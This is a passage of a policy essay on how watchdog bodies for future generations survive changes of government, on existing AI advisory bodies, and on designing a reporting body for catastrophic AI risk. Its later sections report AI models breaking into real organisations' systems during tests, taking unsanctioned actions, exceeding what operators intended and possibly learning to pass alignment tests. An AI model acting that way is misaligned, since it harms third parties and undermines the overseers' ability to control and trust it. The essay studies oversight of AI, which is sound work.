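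In July 2010, two months after the Conservative-Liberal Democrat coalition took office, the environment secretary, Caroline Spelman, announced that she would stop funding the UK's Sustainable Development Commission. It closed in March 2011. Spelman said she needed to cut spending and planned to make sustainable development part of every department's ordinary work, which she would oversee herself. Jones and colleagues suspect that the commission's criticism also counted against it, but concede that the motives are unclear.

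This case fits poorly with the theory that politicians abolish strong bodies and tolerate weak ones, because the commission was about as weak as a watchdog can be. It had no statute, so ministers could end it by withdrawing its money, without having to win a vote on whether it should exist. Jones and colleagues quote the view that its end "created a shared understanding of the fragility of a purely administrative structure" in Wales, which gave its own commissioner a statutory basis a few years later.

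### The bodies that lasted

Finland's parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993, during a deep recession that followed the collapse of trade with the Soviet Union, and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are MPs from all parties, in proportion to their seats. Once each parliamentary term, the government writes a report on the country's future, and the committee prepares parliament's response. The committee has little formal power over bills, but Jones and colleagues find that governments have tended to adopt its responses.

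When a new party takes power in Finland, some of its MPs have usually sat on the committee already, so the party has less reason to see the committee as an opponent. But having MPs as members also means the committee can hardly act as an outside critic. Kopča calls it debatable whether the committee truly represents future generations, because its goal is to promote future interests.

New Zealand's Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment is closer to a watchdog. A 1986 law created the post. The commissioner investigates and reports but cannot issue orders. The commissioner is an officer of Parliament, so the House of Representatives recommends the appointment and a parliamentary committee considers the budget. The post has outlasted at least five changes of governing party. Simon Upton, who took over in 2017, had been an environment minister for the conservative National Party, which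 makes it harder for that side to dismiss his reports as the work of opponents.

Debisso and Szabó (2021) say the New Zealand and Welsh commissioners are much closer to Hungary's model than Norway's children's ombudsperson is. If so, the model itself doesn't explain why Hungary's office lost its powers. Constitutional protection doesn't explain why New Zealand's office survived either, since a simple majority in the country's single-chamber parliament could abolish it. New Zealand has already closed one such body, the Commission for the Future, which lasted only from 1977 to 1982.

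The Welsh post has survived a change of government, though this was a fairly easy test. In March 2026, a Senedd committee with members from Plaid Cymru, Labour, the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats called for a stronger Act, according to The Good Lobby (2026), a campaign group. Plaid Cymru took office two months later. Walker welcomed its plans for food, renewable energy and nature, but pressed for the nature targets to be legally binding. A government that opposed the Act would be a much harder test. The worst recent setback came under Labour, the party that created the post. The office had its budget cut by 5% and lost a fifth of its staff in April 2024, its deputy commissioner told Kopča.

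The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales is now trying to give more politicians a stake in the work. His paper *A Senedd for Future Generations* (2026) proposes a committee on the Finnish model, which could include the chairs of all the other committees, and a cross-party group for which his office would provide the secretariat. This looks like good protection for the office, because a minister who wanted to close it would have to face members who used its work. The paper also reports that Scotland's parliament decided after a review to dissolve its small Futures Forum as a company, but set up a new futures service inside parliament to continue that sort of work.

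### Threats in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to repeal the UK's Climate Change Act if her party won the next election. Reform UK, which was leading the opinion polls, also wanted to abandon the net zero emissions target. Repeal would remove both the carbon budgets and the legal basis of the Climate Change Committee. Neither party is in government, so the Act is still in force, and the next general election is not due until 2029.

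The promise matters because it shows that support from all parties at the start, though worth having, can be lost. Most Conservative MPs backed the Act in 2008, and a Conservative government tightened its main target in 2019. MPs of every major party used the committee's work in debates for a decade, but one of those parties still turned against the Act.

New Zealand's Climate Change Commission, which advises on emissions targets and monitors progress, also had almost unanimous support when it began in 2019. In October 2025 ministers chose a weaker target for methane, although the commission had recommended a stronger one. The following month they announced that the commission would no longer advise on the government's plans for cutting emissions, but would keep other work, including monitoring. New Zealand held an election in November 2026, and the new parliament can confirm the change,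 reverse it or go further.

The announcement left the older environment commissioner alone. One likely reason is that the commissioner belongs to Parliament, whereas the climate commission depends on ministers for its money and members. Another is that the climate commission's advice feeds directly into targets that cost farmers money.

The third threat is a general review. In April 2025 the UK's Cabinet Office told departments to justify each of their arm's-length bodies, public organisations that work at some distance from ministers. Departments were to close, merge or take over any they could not justify. The Labour government's review targets cost and duplication rather than any one interest, but a small advisory body is an easy saving. The Animal Sentience Committee was still publishing findings in November 2026.

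The Act requires ministers to maintain that committee, so they could not lawfully abolish it without going back to Parliament. If they wanted to save money, the simplest proposal would be to merge it with the older Animal Welfare Committee, but that would risk losing the newer committee's separate test of due regard.

### What the usual protections are worth

| Body | Legal basis | Who chooses its head or members | What happened |
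|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's commissioner | Statute | The Speaker, from a shortlist by MPs and academics | Empty from 2006 |
| Hungary's commissioner | Constitution and statute | Two-thirds of parliament | Downgraded in 2012 |
| UK Sustainable Development Commission | None of its own | Ministers | Closed in 2011 |
| Welsh commissioner | Statute | The First Minister, after a Senedd hearing | In office since 2016 |
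| Finland's committee | Parliament's own rules | Parliament; all parties have seats | Running since 1993 |
| New Zealand's environment commissioner | Statute | The House of Representatives | In office since 1987 |

A statute is worth having because it usually forces ministers to defend a closure in parliament. Kopča's Welsh interviewee was reassured that only a new law could abolish her office. Israel's commissioner had the same legal protection, but it did not help once the Speaker declined to fill the post. The Welsh office could face this problem in 2030, when Walker's term ends. Constitutional standing seems less useful than it sounds, since it did not protect the one body that had it from a party that could rewrite the constitution.

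Advisory bodies within parliament have the best record of surviving a change of government, but their survival depends on who does the work. Finland's Committee for the Future and the UK's Environmental Audit Committee are made up of MPs, and both have outlasted changes of governing party. Israel's commission was also part of parliament, but Knesset members Levin and Gafni saw it as an outsider looking over their shoulders.

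Cross-party appointment mostly protects a body from having a partisan in charge. Israel's selection panel had three MPs and three academics, and a candidate needed four votes, but this gave the politicians who arrived in 2006 no reason to keep the office. Choosing someone with no party ties isn't essential. Sophie Howe's Labour background raised doubts in Wales, but her office survived, and New Zealand has done well with a former minister.

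Publicity can help or hurt a commission's chances of survival. Rachlevsky wondered whether the Israeli commission would have survived if Shoham had spoken only to members of the Knesset and stayed out of the news. But Shoham would have had less influence that way. A commission would probably do better to find allies before it is under threat, including some in the parties that might win the next election.

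These conclusions rest on only six main cases. With six bodies and five kinds of protection, several explanations will fit equally well, and one more closure could overturn any of them. The cases are also the famous ones, and a little-known committee that a government closed in its third year would be unlikely to appear in this literature. Every closure came within two years after a new government took office, but the surviving bodies went through more changes of government than the closed ones did. A change of government is therefore an opportunity for closure rather than a sufficient cause.

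Kopča chose his two cases from von Knebel's ranking of nine institutions for future generations, in which Wales scored 4.1 out of 5 and Israel 1.5. But longevity is one of the seven things von Knebel rated, so a closed body was bound to score badly, and the ranking can't explain why some bodies last.

A drafter can still easily prevent the kind of vacancy that ended the Israeli office. The law could keep a commissioner in post until a successor starts, and give the job to the selection panel's first choice if nobody makes an appointment by a fixed date.

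## AI advisory bodies that already report to governments

Several standing bodies already advise governments on AI, but none has all four parts of a reporting body for catastrophic AI risk, the danger that AI systems cause or enable mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Most lack anyone who is required to answer them. The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights comes closest, because it has the power to report, though no duty to, and ministers reply to it by convention. However, it represents human rights in general rather than catastrophic AI risk in particular.

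| Body | Protected interest | Must it report? | Who receives the report | Who must reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | None as such; it watches for serious risks from general-purpose AI | No, but it may send alerts | The European Commission's AI Office | Nobody under the AI Act |
| UN scientific panel | None; it covers opportunities as well as risks | Yes, every year | UN member states | Nobody |
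| International AI Safety Report | Safety from general-purpose AI | No law requires it | The governments that back it | Nobody |
| US National AI Advisory Committee | None; its remit includes American competitiveness | Yes, at least every three years | The president and Congress | Probably the president, within a year |
| UK AI Security Institute | Public safety and national security | No | Ministers | Nobody |
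| UK Joint Committee on Human Rights | Human rights | No, it chooses its inquiries | Both Houses of Parliament | Ministers, by convention, within two months |

Another difference from the Animal Sentience Committee is that the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report summarise research rather than judge particular government decisions. When the Committee reports on a bill, ministers have to defend what they did, or at least describe it. A minister who receives a summary of the evidence on AI can agree with all of it and change nothing. A duty to reply to such a summary would probably produce only a polite acknowledgement, because the summary contains no requests for ministers to answer.

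### The EU's alerts

The EU's scientific panel of independent experts can trigger the most serious consequences. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, created the panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. These models, such as the ones behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. The Commission appointed 60 experts on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms, along with a separate advisory forum, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

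The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a model. Under Article 90 of the Act, it needs reason to suspect either that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it is powerful enough to count as a model with "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its developer. (The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.) The alert has to set out the facts and the panel's reasons, and name a contact at the company. To get documents from a developer, the panel has to ask the Commission to request them.

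Once an alert arrives, the Commission informs the board that represents the member states and may then investigate. It can require documents, test the model and tell the company to reduce the risk. If that isn't enough, it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. Neither the Animal Sentience Committee nor the Welsh commissioner can trigger a comparable process. But the Act does not require the Commission to follow up an alert or publish its reasons for not doing so.

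No alert appears to have become public. The European Commission's web page *AI Scientific Panel*, updated on 5 November 2026, mentions none. It records a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which people lost control of models and about self-improving AI, which are the kinds of danger alerts exist for. The panel may have sent an alert in confidence, since members sign a declaration of confidentiality. Or it may have seen little point, because an alert is most useful when the AI Office doesn't yet know about a problem, and the Office plainly knew about these incidents.

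The alerts were also unavailable for the first ten of the twelve months when the Commission needed them most, because it had not yet appointed the panel. The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, a year before the Commission gained its full powers to investigate. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts in the meantime.

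The panel's founding regulation, published on EUR-Lex, requires the Commission to pick members through an open call, using objective criteria. No country may have more than three nationals on the panel. The members chose their own chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which gives them somewhat more independence than the Animal Sentience Committee has. As with hen welfare, many of the people who know enough to judge have worked with the industry. One member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission manages such ties mainly by publishing declarations of interest.

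The panel's alerts concern companies' models, not the government conduct that a reporting body judges. If the Commission enforced the Act weakly, the panel could complain in its ordinary advice but could not send an alert about it.

### Summaries of the science

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It appointed the panel's 40 members the following February for three-year terms, drawing them from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the vote to appoint them was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. The American opposition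 matters more than a single vote would suggest, because most of the leading companies that train the most capable models are American.

The panel must produce an annual report for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting first held in Geneva in July 2026, according to UN News (2026). UN India's *AI explained* describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory". Governments can use its reports when they make policy, but the panel does not criticise their choices.

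The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the UN panel's first report, came out less than five months after the panel's members were appointed. It assesses opportunities and impacts as well as risks, and UN officials promoted it on that basis. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, said that the potential was great but that delay was becoming more harmful. Amandeep Singh Gill, his envoy for digital technology, emphasised workers who lose their jobs and countries that fall behind. Governments can easily ignore these problems because none has to respond to the report, although Gill said they are now "impossible to set aside".

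Experience with climate advice suggests that a global summary will have little direct effect on national debates. MPs cited the UK's Climate Change Committee far more often than the UN's climate panel, perhaps because the committee advised ministers on how to meet their own targets, and MPs could judge ministers against that advice. A global summary can still help a small national body, which can cite the evidence instead of paying to collect it.

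The *International AI Safety Report* is older than the UN panel and has a narrower subject. Countries at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit commissioned it, and 96 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, published the first full edition in January 2025. It covers the risks of general-purpose AI and ways to reduce them, which makes it more relevant to catastrophic risk than the UN's report. But the experts deliberately made no policy recommendations, so ministers have none to accept or reject.

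Annual publication proved too slow, so Bengio's group issued a "Key Update" in October 2025, followed by a second full edition in February 2026. No statute requires another edition. The UK AI Security Institute has provided the secretariat, so a British government that lost interest could seriously disrupt the series by withdrawing that support without asking Parliament, much as ministers closed the Sustainable Development Commission by withdrawing its funding.

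Bengio also sits on the EU panel. These bodies draw on the same research and some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### The American committee

The US National AI Advisory Committee has a stronger legal basis than most of these bodies because Congress required it in a law that took effect at the start of 2021. The commerce secretary appoints the members, who advise the president and must report to the president and Congress at least once every three years. Under the law, they also assess whether the federal AI initiative deals adequately with ethical, legal, safety and security issues, although their remit covers American competitiveness too.

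The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 seems to require a reply. When a committee that advises the president publishes a report to the president, the president or a delegate has a year to tell Congress what the government proposes to do about the recommendations, or why it will do nothing. The wording of this comply-or-explain rule appears to cover the AI committee, but there is no obvious penalty for breaking it, and Congress would have to notice if no reply arrived.

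The committee began work under President Biden in 2022 and drew up advice for the incoming Trump administration around the start of 2025. It is unclear whether it is still active. Only Congress can remove the requirement to have a committee, but a commerce secretary who didn't want its advice could leave its seats empty, as the Speaker of the Knesset did with the post of commissioner in Israel.

### An institute without a statute

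The UK AI Security Institute probably has more influence on its government than any of the bodies above has on the governments it advises. It was founded in November 2023 and employs over a hundred technical experts, who test new models for dangerous abilities. It is a research organisation inside a government department and has no statute, so ministers could close or reorganise it without passing a law.

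Developers give the Institute access to their models voluntarily. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before their release, but warns that this access has been under threat. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, raises the same concern, pointing out that cooperation does not guarantee early access to a model, or any action when the Institute and a company disagree about whether the model is safe. The report lists ten gaps in Britain's framework, including the lack of powers to demand access, require incident reports or stop a release. Seven of the committee's eleven members belong to the governing Labour Party.

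#### A letter to the prime minister

The Institute's influence was easiest to see on 30 November 2026, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read the Commons Liaison Committee parts of a letter from the Institute's directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). They also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof these methods will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

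The same day, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also proposed four principles for an international agreement under Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists them as human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI a force for good.

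The letter can't have caused much of the response, although few reporting bodies have ever had one so quickly. It arrived the day before the hearing, and Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. He had also been talking to the heads of AI companies, and an apparently AI-assisted attack had just hit the work and pensions department. The letter seems to have been written to support a decision that was already well advanced. The Institute's earlier, private advice may have mattered a good deal, since Burnham named it as one of the sources of his intervention. To judge its influence, an evaluator would need to see that advice, with dates.

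Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told Burnham that the principles echoed the committee's report from twelve days earlier. The two overlap on incident reporting and independent verification. But the committee wanted legal powers, and Burnham was offering principles for other governments to discuss, so by a strict count of recommendations the committee had achieved very little.

The public saw the letter because Burnham asked the Institute to publish it. The Institute has no reporting duty that would oblige it to publish a letter he disliked. Its dealings with Parliament have also been uneven. In September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026), as the business committee was then called, complained that the Institute had taken almost two months to respond to a meeting request and had then offered a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences.

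Ministers do pass on some of the Institute's findings to Parliament. On the day of that complaint, the AI minister told Parliament about several cases over the summer in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). He cited the Institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. That is useful for MPs to know, but in this case the government chose which of the Institute's results to show them.

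#### The promise of a law

Early in its term, the Labour government responded to a select committee report by promising to put the Institute on a statutory footing. It also agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said it would soon consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, from SCL, a professional body for technology lawyers, records that the statutory footing was meant to strengthen the Institute's role in "voluntary collaboration". So even the promised law might not have let the Institute demand a model from a company that refused.

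Ministers have not delivered that law, and the government now sounds less keen on legislating. In October, Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary" and compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors. He said Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but the state lacked the capability to enforce them. The comparison is a little awkward for the government because the Institute, despite its expertise, has to ask for access, while those inspectors had a legal right to enter a mill.

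On 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that an AI law was "not something any one country could pass". Constantin (2026) reports the argument that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models. This is a serious objection to rules that burden developers, since most of them are abroad and could delay a British release, but a much weaker one to a short Act that guarantees the Institute's existence and has it report to Parliament, which would require nothing of the companies.

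### A human rights committee takes up AI

The Joint Committee on Human Rights is an example of an existing committee that took up AI while protecting a different interest. It has six members from each House of Parliament and examines how laws and policies affect human rights. It opened its AI inquiry in July 2025, held ten public evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions. Like the Environmental Audit Committee, it can scrutinise every department, and its members thought this made it well suited to examining a technology with so many uses.

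Extreme risk came up early in the inquiry. In *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into artificial intelligence and human rights*, Alton (2025), then the committee's chair, describes quoting Stephen Hawking and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton on the existential threats posed by AI. In January 2026 the committee heard from Iulian Serban of LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded to develop safer AI. But the inquiry's focus on human rights shaped who else gave evidence. According to the inquiry's web page, the UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, Google sent its head of human rights and Meta sent a senior privacy officer. They are the right people to ask about discrimination and personal data, but other staff at those companies would know whether a model might escape its operators' control.

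The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. The report describes deepfake sexual images, the profiling of prisoners and face recognition in public places, and its summary concentrates on equality, privacy and the right to a remedy. The summary doesn't mention human extinction or loss of control, although Alton had used those threats to explain why the inquiry mattered. The committee built its main case on harms already happening to identifiable people. This was a reasonable choice for a human rights committee, which can point to a prisoner whom an algorithm misjudged and to the right that was breached.

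The committee called for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. It wanted responsibility to fall on those best able to prevent harm, because developers can currently pass much of their liability to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including duties of due diligence for developers and a ban on systems that infer people's emotions. Several of these could reduce catastrophic risk as a side effect. For example, a regulator with strong sanctions could later regulate dangerous models if Parliament gave it the remit and staff.

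The government had two months to reply, until 14 November. No reply had appeared by 17 November, when campaigners and academics wrote to Burnham to complain. They were concerned that the silence reflected a wider neglect of human rights in AI policy (Open Rights Group, *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation*, 2026). It could also mean that ministers had not agreed among themselves, as Burnham was about to announce a change of direction on AI. The committee has no remedy because the deadline rests on convention, whereas ministers have a firmer obligation to reply to the Animal Sentience Committee.

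Reynolds's remarks in December suggest that the committee will not get its bill soon. The business committee's report is a closer test for catastrophic risk because it covers containing models during training and the power to stop a release. Under the same two-month convention, ministers are due to reply to that committee by 18 January 2027.

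## Adapting the model to catastrophic AI risk

The proposals closest to a reporting body for catastrophic AI risk are mostly for bodies that would cover AI as one concern among several. Jones and colleagues, who research existential risk at Cambridge, suggest building such a body in stages. MPs and peers would first form an all-party group, which needs only about ten interested members and has no formal powers. Research institutes would set up an expert panel to advise government. Eventually Parliament would create a Joint Committee on Future Generations, modelled on the Joint Committee on Human Rights, to check every government bill. Its mandate would explicitly cover existential risks from technology, because only one of the bodies they studied, Israel's commission, had a mandate to consider technological risks. Jones later worked to establish the all-party group, which supported the development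 of a Welfare of Future Generations Bill.

An AI committee that only checked bills would miss the UK's main gap, which is the absence of a law that ministers promised but never introduced. As well as checking bills, the committee would need to start its own inquiries, as the human rights committee does.

Another British proposal would create a chief risk officer who reports to Parliament, eight government units that are each responsible for particular risks, and an independent institute for extreme risks. Someone would then be responsible for each risk, so departments would overlook fewer of them. But an officer who also covered pandemics and nuclear war might neglect AI in a year when one of those was in the news.

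The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights in the Digital Age* (2023) argues for an AI Safety Commissioner, an independent statutory office that would champion the public interest. It recommends that every country create such an office and strengthen its existing regulators in the meantime. This is the closest of the proposals to the Welsh model. But it focuses mainly on human rights, and the same focus led the UK's human rights committee to concentrate on harms that are already happening.

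Critics of such bodies object that a duty to protect the long term is too vague. The staff can work on whatever interests them, or whatever the best-organised lobby wants, and outsiders can't easily show that they have neglected their duty. For AI, that lobby would probably be the frontier developers, who also employ many of the experts. A narrower remit helps, because people can agree far more easily on whether an AI system helped someone make a pathogen than on what people in 2100 would want. Paid forecasters and red teams (people hired to find flaws) could then check the body's work.

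But the remit should not be too narrow. Jones and colleagues cite a definition of global catastrophic risk that starts at the death of about 10% of the world's population, or more than 800 million people. A pandemic that killed 100 million would not meet that definition. A national body needs a lower threshold, and its remit has to cover warning signs as well as the catastrophe itself.

### The case for a regulator instead

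Some campaigners think only a regulator with the power to stop a company would be enough. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes turning the UK AI Security Institute into such a regulator, which would issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. Data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second would need a compute licence and would have to know who their customers are. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would need a third licence, which the regulator would grant automatically if the application added no significant new abilities. A board could order a model to be shut down.

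The compute licence would apply more widely than the training licence. A data centre at the compute licence's threshold would have to run at full capacity for about three years to reach 10^25 operations, so the regulator would know about many sites that could never train a frontier model on their own.

A reporting body can't do any of this. If a company is about to release a model that could help to kill a million people, a critical report with a reply due in three months is inadequate. But ControlAI's proposal needs a government willing to confront the industry. For example, it would ban AI systems from improving other AI systems, a practice frontier developers already rely on in their research. British ministers have become less keen on an AI law, so they seem unlikely to adopt this proposal soon.

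A regulator would also need monitoring. ControlAI's plan includes a scientific advisory group, but the group would advise the regulator's own board, so Parliament might never learn that the board had ignored it. Until a regulator exists, a reporting body could ask ministers twice a year why there isn't one. After that, it could tell Parliament when the board ignores the group's advice.

### The danger arises in companies

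The Animal Sentience Committee can examine a policy because ministers made it, but companies make most of the dangerous decisions about AI, and ministers may not hear of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, none involving a ministerial decision, in which the company's Claude models got into other organisations' real systems. The models were taking security tests that were supposed to have no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left the tests connected.

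Another example took longer to come out. Anthropic has filters that are meant to stop its models helping anyone to build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company did not run them on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The public learned of this from Anthropic's own risk report in August. (Governments can create danger too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that in nine of 43 runs of a test by the UK institute, a Claude model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.)

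The body should still examine the government's conduct, but its right to information should extend to information held by companies. It would ask what ministers knew about a developer, what they could have found out and what they did about it. If a recommendation needs a company to act, the minister's reply should name the legal power the government will use, or admit that it has none. Having to publish that admission several times a year would strengthen the campaigners' case. The developer should also reply, under a comply-or-explain rule.

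The remaining problem is that most frontier developers are outside Britain. A British law has some power over a company that wants British customers, but much less over one that keeps its most capable model for its own staff. Anthropic's August report disclosed an unreleased model that the company has no plans to sell.

### The important facts are private

METR, a non-profit in California that evaluates frontier models, has shown how much an outsider can learn with a company's permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from the AI agents they use internally. METR then reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in more depth.

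| METR's work | What METR saw | What Anthropic could remove | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026, on models with aims their developers did not intend | The internal version of the risk report | Any part, or the whole review; it removed nothing | Risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| November 2026, on AI that automates research | The private report and extensive other data | Any non-public information | Risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |
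| November 2026, on the pace of progress | Internal data and about fifteen interviews with staff | Any non-public information; it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative | Models were probably improving about twice as fast as before |

The first row comes from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The second comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and the third from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

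Seeing the private material changed what the reviewers thought. In public, Anthropic had said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was compatible with that number, but few readers would have guessed it. In October, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

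The review also helped bring a missed incident to light before METR wrote anything. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins and found three. In August, while assembling material to share with METR, it noticed a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. This is unusually good evidence that expecting scrutiny changes behaviour, because the account of what prompted the discovery comes from Anthropic itself and is unflattering to the company.

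But METR depended on Anthropic for access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees desks and company equipment but kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, partly because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given.

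A law could give the body a right to see companies' material and let somebody other than the company decide what stays secret. Forcing companies to publish everything would be a mistake. Anthropic told METR that it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers", and a body reporting on catastrophic risk should not want to accelerate them either. The body should describe the kinds of evidence it could not print and how far its conclusions depend on them, as METR did. A few MPs and peers should be able to read the full version. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee is a model for this, since its members see classified papers and publish reports with the sensitive passages blanked out.

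The public would still have to take a good deal on trust. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment, and a secret annex read by nine politicians doesn't solve that problem. METR learned a lot from a frank internal report, but compulsion could make such reports less candid, because companies that expect officials to read them may have lawyers write them.

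### Models change faster than ministers reply

The length of cyber tasks that leading models can reliably complete has been doubling every five months. If this continues, it will grow by about 30% during a 60-day wait for a reply, by 50% in three months and by 125% in 178 days, which is how long the government took to reply on glue traps.

Reviews also take time. Anthropic's August report covered the period up to 15 July. METR's reviews came out 67 and 83 days after the report, the second of them 113 days after the end of the period it covered. By then Anthropic's staff could have been working with a newer model. Brinsa points out that the date a model becomes available inside the company may matter more than its public launch, because the company can already use it to help build its successor.

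Delay does have some benefits. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, in which Anthropic had argued that the risk of its models automating research was very low. The reviewers thought the report's evidence was inadequate, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". They agreed with the conclusion anyway, because tests after the model's release had shown what it couldn't do. An immediate review would not have had those results.

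The law should therefore set a fixed timetable for ordinary reports and require ministers to answer urgent warnings within days. The body can also make conditional recommendations. For example, it might ask ministers to say in advance what they would do if two developers reported that a model could carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. Ministers would then have a plan if this happened, or would at least have to explain why they had ignored the question.

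A deadline for replies can produce quick replies with no substance, and it will not make Parliament legislate faster. Ministers will also stop reading urgent warnings if the body issues them too often.

### There is no run of past catastrophes

A fiscal council can point to its past forecasts, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to learn from, and we would learn little from a decade without one. If the chance of catastrophe were the same every year, ten years without one would rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, only annual risks above about 26%, because 0.74 to the tenth power is about 0.05. An annual risk of 5%, which most people would consider intolerable, would leave a 60% chance of ten years without a catastrophe.

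Direct measurement is not much better. Cotra says the science of losing control of AI is at an early stage and has no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment test results, but training may have taught the models only to do well on the tests.

Even the pace of progress, which companies track closely, is hard to measure. METR's main estimate from benchmark scores was that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gave 1.4. The summary line of ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) had "twice as quickly as last year", with no range. A reporting body should put the range in its first sentence, so that journalists in a hurry don't leave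 it out by accident.

Near misses are the best substitute for past catastrophes. Aviation investigators learn from planes that nearly collided, and a reporting body could collect cases in which an agent left its test environment or a safeguard failed. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, a unit in the prime minister's office, already trains civil servants to look for "weak signals" of important events, according to Jones and colleagues. The reporting body could also publish short-term forecasts, such as the number of break-ins by AI agents that developers will report in the next six months, and track how accurate they are.

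Accurate forecasts of small incidents wouldn't prove that the body was right about large ones, because an AI system might seize control in a way that resembled none of the near misses. If the body did help to prevent a catastrophe, there would be no visible event to show it, and a later minister could cite the quiet years as a reason to close the body.

### Experts disagree, and many have ties to developers

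METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR took no payment for the assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and notes that accountants who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside.

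Those ties did not stop METR from criticising Anthropic's evidence or suggesting that its models had passed a warning threshold. They could still have a subtler effect on which questions seem worth asking. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators should own no shares in the companies they examine, but that rule does not cover friendships.

As with hen welfare, banning members with ties to the industry would exclude most of the experts. A better approach would combine specialists with people from fields such as nuclear safety, statistics and accident investigation, ban payments from developers, and require a gap between working for a developer and serving on the body, whichever comes first. The law on Israel's commissioner barred anyone who had been active in politics in the previous two years, and two years would be a reasonable start here.

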